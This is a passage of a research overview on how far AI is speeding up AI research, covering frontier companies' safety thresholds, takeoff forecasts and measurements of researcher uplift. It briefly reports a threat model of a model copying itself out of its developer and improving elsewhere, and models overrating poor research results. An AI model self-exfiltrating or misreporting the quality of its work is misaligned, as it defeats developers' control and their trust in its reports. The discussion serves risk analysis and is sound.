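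A faster baseline rate of algorithmic progress does not change these results much. With a baseline of 10 times a year, the upper of the two central estimates for the frontier, the two cases give 3.2 and 2.6 years. Someone who expected a milestone in five years and then learned that algorithmic progress had just permanently doubled from its baseline of 3 times a year should expect it in about three and a half. That difference of about a year and a half is a large change to a research plan, but it is smaller than the existing uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive.

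A doubling matters more for what it may lead to than for the months it saves. Faster research produces models that are better at research, so the speed-up may grow beyond two. A doubling would also be evidence of how capable AI has already become. In April 2026, Greenblatt's median forecast was that AI would fully automate coding in four years. Convincing evidence that uplift at Anthropic was already 4 would have cut that to about 1.3 years. Almost all of the change would have come from learning that AI systems were closer to the milestone than Greenblatt had thought, rather than from the faster progress itself.

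### Why companies treat faster research as a danger

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. One danger it describes is "adaptation lag". Developers have to design and test protections for each new capability, and governments have to learn that it exists before they can respond. Neither process speeds up just because research does. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. In the overnight case above, those two years would contain almost three years of advances. When the paper was written, official testing bodies examined models only before public release, so a government might not hear about models a company was using internally.

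The other danger is that the ability to do AI research spreads. An ordinary stolen model slowly becomes outdated, but a thief could use one that does AI research to build stronger models without first recruiting a team of experts. Clymer and colleagues also consider a model that copies itself out of the company and continues to improve elsewhere. They add that wider access could strengthen defenses and spread the benefits of AI, but urge caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

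Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, gives the similar reason that faster AI research could make all the other threats it tracks develop very quickly. Its threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both what the company would otherwise have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much AI help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the change and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

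A footnote explains the doubling as two years of baseline progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined growth is ninefold and the threshold is about 81-fold. If AI can speed up only the algorithmic part, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold in the year, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress. The policy originally described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April change log that it had never meant this. The same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview put the effect of AI well short of a doubling.

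Anthropic promises that once the threshold is crossed, it will pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, use AI to search those logs for problems, and produce risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends more for the whole industry, including security that could stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

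OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is closer to adding staff than to speeding up existing staff, and OpenAI treats it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. A model reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman research agent or when it allows a full generation of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, because its oversight might no longer keep up with new risks, including losing control of the system.

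OpenAI may change these levels. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it was still applying the existing version, under which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity.

The first level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, is reached when a model's help leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates." The framework doesn't put a number on that acceleration. The second level is reached when a model can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends stricter protection against model theft at the second level, because a thief with enough chips could then quickly develop far more powerful systems.

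METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used another threshold in a 2025 pilot survey. They asked participants how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029, meaning two years with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on general questions.

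Greenblatt's rule converts these lines to a common scale. The last column is based on the assumptions that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms and that AI help does not change how fast compute grows.

| Line | What speeds up | Factor | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of algorithmic progress | Better methods only | 2 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Overall progress | 2 | 5.3 |
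| METR survey question | Overall progress | 3 | 12 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of models | 5 | 34 |
| Google, acceleration level | Overall progress | "Substantially" | Not defined |

The figure for OpenAI is only rough, because it lies just outside the range for which Greenblatt trusts the rule. Even so, the gap between OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's is much larger than the numbers 5 and 2 suggest. A company could pass the point at which Anthropic would declare a dramatic acceleration, then increase its uplift several times over before it had to halt under the speed test in OpenAI's framework. It might well meet the separate test for a superhuman research agent first.

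*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, calls the fivefold figure too permissive and says nobody can measure it because OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months". It proposes a halt when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as tested by an independent body.

Anthropic's threshold is lower but similarly hard to measure. There is no agreed unit for aggregate capabilities, and METR had to define equal performance as what an imaginary panel of experts would judge to be equal. Published estimates of algorithmic progress are also too imprecise, because a jump from 3 to 9 times a year would fall well within their uncertainty. Companies can measure progress better with their own records, and Google says that it may judge its research thresholds partly by how much AI has sped up its own work.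 Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' results. According to the May critique, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 that no external evaluator had examined.

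## The forecast that put crunch time in the mid-2020s

The most detailed argument that crunch time would begin in the mid-2020s is based on Takeoff Speeds, an economic model of AI progress that Tom Davidson published in 2023. With Davidson's settings, by about 2040 AI could do all the work people do. In early 2025, another forecaster used newer data and got a date near 2030, with crunch time starting between 2025 and 2028. In both versions, crunch time can start before AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and most of the acceleration comes close to the end.

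### How the model works

Davidson starts by guessing that training an AI that could do every task in the economy would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP of effective compute, meaning the compute needed with 2022 algorithms. Training GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The next estimate is how much less compute a weaker but still useful system would need. Davidson's best guess, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, which in turn takes 100 times more than AI that can perform 1%. The full gap from 1% to 100% is therefore six orders of magnitude. Davidson based this gap on seven considerations, including how AI abilities in different fields change as models grow and how animal behavior changes with brain size. In the original model, AI reaches 1% at about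 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and 20% at about 10<sup>32</sup>.

The model then runs forward in time, repeating four steps:

1. Companies spend more on chips and the chips improve. This sets the physical compute of the largest training run.
2. Research improves the algorithms. Each doubling of research inputs (labor and computing power) produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency.
3. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which determines the share of tasks AI could do.
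4. AI takes over that share of the research on chips and software, which adds to the inputs for the next round.

In the model from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, investment also jumps when society wakes up to AI. Reaching the model's milestones requires both training a capable system and having enough computing power to run a copy of it for every person doing the work.

With the original settings, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them about three and a half years later. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually and continuously but is still steep.

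The model's dates depend far more on the assumptions entered than on its structure. One early user entered different assumptions and got 4% of AI research tasks automated in 2024, 32% in 2026 and an intelligence explosion in mid-2028.

### Two changes that took a decade off the date

The 2025 revision kept the structure and changed two inputs.

| Settings | AI could do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
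| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The revision first changed the growth rate of effective compute, which Davidson had put at about 2.5-fold a year. His model also capped training at 10% of the world's AI computing power, so growth in physical compute fell to about 25% a year after 2029. The revision instead used Epoch AI's trends, which come to about 12-fold a year. To reproduce the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, it assumed that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4<sup>1.25</sup> is about 3.

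The revision describes this as scaling five times faster than Davidson expected, which overstates the change. The yearly multiplier is about five times larger, but capability in the model depends on orders of magnitude. A 12-fold yearly increase is 1.08 orders of magnitude and a 2.5-fold increase is 0.40, so progress in the model is about 2.7 times as fast. At that rate, crossing the gap of six orders of magnitude would take five and a half years instead of fifteen, even with no help from AI.

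The second change is more debatable. Davidson had fixed the requirement for full automation in advance, whereas the revision calculated it from what existing systems could do. It estimated that o1, OpenAI's leading model of late 2024, had used about 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP, and guessed that systems of that generation could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. It then applied Davidson's gap, under which a system that can automate 1% of tasks is six orders of magnitude short of full automation, and one at 2.5% is about 5.3 short. Adding 5.3 orders of magnitude to 10<sup>27</sup> gives 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, which is 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10<sup>36</sup>.

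### Three scenarios

For its scenarios the revision switched from the full model to a spreadsheet, which made it easier to set growth rates year by year.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that late-2024 AI could do | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap from 1% to 100%, in orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth in physical compute | Stays at 4 to 5 times a year | Slows to about 2.5 times | Slows to 1.5 times |
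| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Stays at 3 times a year | Slows to about 2.25 times | 1.5 times throughout |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035–36 |

The headline date of 2030 is the mean, and the conservative scenario makes it later. Someone who reads "around 2030" as the most likely date will plan on having two more years than in the central scenario.

In the central scenario, AI could do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. The revision defines crunch time as beginning when AI can do 20% of these tasks, so it would start around the end of 2026 and last two to three years. In the conservative scenario, AI does not speed up research significantly until the early 2030s, and companies spend so little on training that the author compares the situation to an "AI winter".

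The spreadsheet leaves out any help AI gives to research until about a year before full automation, so its central date doesn't depend on an early speed-up. The author calculates that ordinary growth would produce AI capable of nearly full automation by 2029 even if AI never sped up research. Evidence that AI is not yet accelerating research is therefore a weak objection to this forecast.

### Little acceleration until the end

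In the revised model of AI speeding up AI research, AI can do a fifth of AI research tasks in 2026 and half in 2027, yet the pace of progress barely changes. Progress speeds up sharply in 2028, when AI is doing more than 80% of the research, and then runs at five to ten times the old pace for one to two years. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, compared with five in the six years before. About three-quarters of those ten orders of magnitude come after full automation.

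A rough calculation shows why. Suppose research needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI does its share instantly and at no cost, and people spend all their time on the rest. If AI does 20% of the work, a person produces at most 1.25 times as much. Greenblatt's rule from the previous section converts this gain into a research speed-up, which gives the overall pace of AI progress if algorithms account for 44% of that progress.

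| Share of research work AI does | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

Going from 0% to 50% adds a fifth to the overall pace, and going from 80% to 95% nearly doubles it. This calculation doesn't use the model's equations, and it is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers would do much more of whatever work AI made easier. But it shows the same pattern as the model, with later increases raising the pace much more than early ones.

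On these assumptions, algorithmic progress doubles when AI does about 71% of the work. In the central scenario, that happens during 2028, more than a year after crunch time begins and less than a year before full automation. A safety organization that waited for a clear doubling before changing its plans would lose more than half of crunch time. The model's estimate of how far progress could then run before improvements became too hard to find is much less reliable than its prediction of a slow start.

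### Weak premises

Nobody has measured what share of AI research the systems of late 2024 could have taken over. The revision cites RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, on which the best models scored about as well as human researchers when given a few hours, though people improved much more with longer. It also cites Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers, who said early automation would come mainly through software engineering. Both suggest that the share was above zero, but neither gives a percentage. As a sanity check, the author reasons that automating 1% of the work of someone paid $500,000 a year should be worth about $500 a month, and guesses that researchers would pay at least that.

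The guess about the starting share affects the forecast date less than the size of the gap does. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, raising the starting share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about one and a half orders, which is less than a year and a half of growth at 12 times a year. Changing the gap from 4.5 to 8 orders of magnitude moves the date by more than three years. The gap therefore deserves more scrutiny, especially since it rests partly on comparisons with animal brains and no AI company's data could have confirmed it in 2025.

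A deeper problem is that the model puts all AI research on one smooth scale. Davidson argues that a skeptic can treat the percentage of tasks as an arbitrary measure of capability. That defense works for the original model, which fixed the end of the scale by other means, but not for the revision, which uses an estimate that real systems can do 2.5% of real tasks. That estimate is only useful if the percentage is an actual share of tasks.

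Experience since then suggests that AI abilities are very uneven. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated the time horizon of the best public models, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which they succeed 50% of the time. As of March 2026, he put it between a month and several years for large programming jobs that are easy to check and need no new ideas, around 20 times longer than on METR's standard tasks. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, his estimate was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

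Greenblatt also gave current models several projects to complete almost alone. On two big programming projects, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that called for good ideas, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, spending most of their effort on small adjustments and choosing poorly among directions. This kind of judgment was improving more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, and Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the judgment of the top human experts. Full automation requires AI to do every one of these tasks, so an average over them is a poor guide to when it will happen. The conservative scenario, with its gap of eight orders of magnitude, allows for this crudely.

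The model also leaves out two delays. It assumes AI does a task as soon as it can, although Davidson's definition gives companies up to a year to make the change. It also assumes a better algorithm improves the leading system at once, whereas a real company has to train a new one. Davidson expects AI companies to adopt AI quickly in their own research, which is plausible because the people building the tools also use them. The training delay is harder to dismiss. When the AI Futures Project added it to its own model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In Takeoff Speeds, a similar change would mostly stretch out the explosive years at the end.

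### How the predictions have done

Some of the central scenario's predictions for the end of 2025 were specific enough to check. In that scenario, frontier AI companies' revenue would grow 3-fold to 10-fold during the year. By December 2025, revenue was about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Anthropic would also probably reach the third of its AI safety levels in the scenario. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The prediction that early agents would start to work also came true.

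However, the scenario was too cautious about the trend. It assumed that growth in compute would begin to slow in 2025 and that gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, would weaken after OpenAI's o3. Greenblatt found that time horizons on METR's tasks doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and came to think more highly of reinforcement learning. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same bias among nearly all forecasters. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

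The aggressive scenario has failed. It projected that revenue would grow tenfold or more in 2025 and that AI could do every economic task by the end of 2026. The revision described this scenario as the closest to the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected AI research to go about twice as fast by the end of 2025.

Much of the sketch for 2026 is too vague to score. The author expected most of society to "wake up" to AGI that year but set no threshold for that. The author also expected tighter oversight and mass layoffs in some industries, but admitted to having no good sense of how large the layoffs would be. No one can say whether AI could readily do 20% of AI research tasks either, because the definition depends on what companies could do with a year's effort.

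The prediction that the pace of progress would barely change in 2026 can be roughly tested, and it looks wrong. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up in the overall pace. By the rough calculation above, AI would need to be doing between 73% and 82% of the research to produce that speed-up, depending on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms. The central scenario has AI at that level in 2028.

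METR's estimate may be too high, and METR itself would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. AI may be one to two years ahead of the central scenario. Or the model may be wrong about how research responds to partial automation, and a company may get a large speed-up while people still do much of the work. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output supports this last explanation, because it suggests that researchers can make good use of extra code even when AI does little else. If it is right, an early speed-up is weaker evidence that full automation is near than the revised model implies.

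The comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is similarly mixed. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and by August 2026 it was 70% to 90%. But the research speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's figure is five months ahead of the scenario.

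### Later forecasts

Other forecasters have since used different methods, and they often forecast different events. Four milestones come up repeatedly:

- An **Automated Coder** is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **AI research parity** means that a company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. People may still add a good deal.
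- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster and date | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff Speeds revision, early 2025 | AI could do all economic tasks | 2027–28 in the central scenario, mean 2030 |
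| METR pilot survey, 2025 | Before 2029, two years with as much growth in effective compute as 2018–2024 | Median of 20% among AI forecasting specialists, 8% among superforecasters |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | AI research parity by the end of 2028 | 30% |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Full automation by the end of 2028: losing all human researchers would slow progress by only about 5% | About 26% |
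| Cotra, early 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra | AI better than top human experts | Early 2030s |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI takes over all of AI research by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
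| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35% to 65%, depending on the author |

OpenAI's entry is a goal, so missing it would not necessarily mean the company had misjudged the odds. The other entries make different assumptions about politics. Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation but mostly not for aggressive efforts to slow AI down, while the November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

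Greenblatt also warns against estimating the time between milestones by subtracting their medians. His medians for AI research parity and for AI that beats top experts are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the time between them, if parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these possible delays add up and push the later median back. The table therefore makes the last interval look longer than the forecasters expect.

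The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project is the closest successor to Takeoff Speeds. It replaces the single scale of automation with two skills, coding and "research taste", which means choosing good directions and learning the right lessons from experiments. The model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons and adjusting for slower growth in compute and for AI's own contribution. Research taste then determines how long it takes to get from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher. With median settings, the group's previous model had put full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The new one puts it about three to five years later, largely because it projects that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated. This smaller speedup is closer to Davidson's projection.

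Their forecasts then moved earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. That month the group added a simpler method based on the coding speed-up. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The method is easy to follow, but its result could easily change because the starting value comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff and from private estimates.

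The November forecast is a much bigger jump. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, all six authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Several simple extrapolations support them, giving dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and most do not assume that automation speeds up progress any further. When the authors kept only the model runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median fell to February 2027.

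This forecast warrants caution. The authors published quickly, warned of possible modeling errors, and could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the probability in that model of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. The most important evidence behind the change was METR's estimate for one company. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range and AI accounts for the same share of it, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and much of the reason for moving the date to 2027 disappears.

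## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depend on how much AI is speeding up research today. AI companies publish plenty of data on how much work their systems do, but a company can give AI a lot of work without getting its next model much sooner. Evidence on how fast the models are improving is scarcer and more useful.

### How much of the work AI does

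Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude, the company's AI system, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, running programs and checking the results as it goes. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of the lines Claude writes, and the code not credited to Claude includes files that no person typed.

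The same report gave the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Kwa used to estimate a researcher uplift of about 2.5. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to this for four years, so Claude did not save it four years of work. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck.

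In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, which divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate AI's share of each on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude counted as leading a task if it took a broad request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. It led 1% of the work in March 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. AI collaborated or led on more than 90% of the work, but no part was fully automated.

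Relying on an AI system to rate its own contribution is a weakness. When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, the ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings therefore look reasonable compared with staff ratings, but staff ratings are an imprecise standard.

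By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each day a person worked. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The eWeek article *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time is also a poor measure of effort. In the trials Greenblatt described for Redwood Research, an agent working on an AI research task spent a lot of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

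Spending has grown even faster. At the prices outside customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in the company's November report. The later figure would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). An outside firm that paid so much would presumably be getting a lot in return, but OpenAI does not pay the outside price for its own models and has commercial reasons to encourage heavy use.

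OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a good deal. Agents were removing many small delays. Questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help had declined, and a team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. People still decided what to work on, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

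### How well AI does the work

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs trained models efficiently.

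A simple calculation shows how much the success rate matters. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. If *s* is the chance of success, the person spends on average:

0.5 + (1 − *s*) × 3 hours

| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Speed-up on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
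| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

On these assumptions, agents saved almost no time on such tasks in March and a useful amount in October. Writing serving code would still go only about 1.1 times as fast. In practice, failed attempts are rarely worthless, and a person can often rescue one with a hint. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

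Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the mix of tasks can change over time. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, but overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which suggests that the rise understates the improvement. An AI classifier judged success in that earlier analysis, which left out tasks with an unclear outcome.

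Anthropic gives each new Claude model a fixed test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark warn that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and they caution against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run. The test also has a fixed goal, and a computer can check every attempt, so it is the kind of work AI does best. Greenblatt found much weaker performance on a research task that needed good ideas.

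Anthropic tried to measure judgment more directly, using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 sessions in which the researcher took a wrong turn. Given only the work before that turn, various models proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It picked the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

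Beating someone at the moments when they went wrong is easier than beating them in general. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If *w* is the share of decisions that researchers get wrong, and the two samples are typical of good and bad decisions, the model's overall win rate is:

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

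This reaches 50% only when *w* is about 68%, so researchers would have to make more bad decisions than good ones before replacing their judgment with the model's would break even. The result still shows why a second opinion could be valuable, if the researcher can tell when to take it. The improvement from 51% to 64% is encouraging for Anthropic but not very precise, because each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points from chance alone.

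Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, described trying to automate small safety research projects with the models of early 2026. On relatively straightforward projects, his system completed work that would have taken an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was that the models made somewhat bad choices and sometimes rated poor results as good. Greenblatt often compensated by having them work much more thoroughly, which meant doing more low-value work. The models' tendency to overrate results is also a reason to be cautious about tests that use an AI judge.

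The same setup produced months of useful work on large programming projects, where the models could easily test each change and recover from their mistakes. Greenblatt believed that little of the research at AI companies is like that, because checking a result often takes an expensive experiment, and choosing or interpreting the experiment takes judgment. He therefore expected skill at easily checked programming to bring only a moderate speed-up before companies ran into another bottleneck. He was not very confident in this, because he thought much current progress comes from research that doesn't require very clever ideas, and very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would speed up that research a lot.

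### Longer tasks

The best-known outside measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR originally estimated that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports an updated doubling time of about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, or about tenfold growth a year. Other fits give about four months. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that.

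By April 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend is therefore hardest to read in the months when AI is supposed to have accelerated research. Even a clear trend would be only indirect evidence of that acceleration, because a longer horizon shows that models can do more but not why, and the doubling time had already shortened before agents were much use to researchers.

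Horizons are also shorter in real research work. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of roughly that length or less, far short of 17 hours, although the tasks and models differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and that the gap was growing.

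In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated that METR's tasks and random tasks inside AI companies differed by a factor of only two or three, and did not think the difference was growing quickly. Part of the disagreement comes from method. Naam used horizons estimated from an index of benchmark scores, so errors in that extrapolation add to the gap, and an 80% threshold penalizes occasional silly failures more than a 50% threshold does. Naam's comparison is a strong objection to expecting a model with a projected horizon of several weeks to do several weeks of a researcher's job. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI is speeding up research now, because agents that reliably handle half-hour chores can still save a lot of time.

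### How much faster people work

In a March 2026 Anthropic poll, 130 employees from its research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about 4 times as much output, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall picture plausible.

Critics have asked for much more detail. In April, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, asked exactly what Anthropic's questions were and how long people had spent answering them. He also asked the company to state its own precise estimate, and preferably those of senior staff. METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the results gave "little evidence" about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing,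 and because people answer such questions badly.

METR had seen this last problem in its own research. In early 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks from projects they knew well. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken about 20% longer when they could use it.

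The trial is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable, and its developers had limited experience with AI tools. But it still gives reason to doubt self-reports. Developers who felt 1.2 times as fast were working at about 0.83 times their normal speed, so they overstated the effect by a factor of 1.44. Nobody knows whether the bias is still that size, but if Anthropic's staff overstated their fourfold gain by the same factor, the real gain would be about 2.8-fold, close to Kwa's estimates from code output.

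METR has tried to measure the current speedup, but developers now like AI so much that too few will accept tasks without it for a proper trial, which is some evidence that the tools help. METR turned to surveys instead, and Kwa notes that a wide range of engineers and researchers reported working about twice as fast. The most rigorous method therefore became impractical just as the effect became large enough to matter, and the remaining estimates rely on self-reports, which the earlier trial had discredited.

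Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold uplift from internal models. This is the least reliable number, since it lacks even the method of the March poll. Still, the bias would have to be very large for there to be no real gain.

### Whether the models are improving faster

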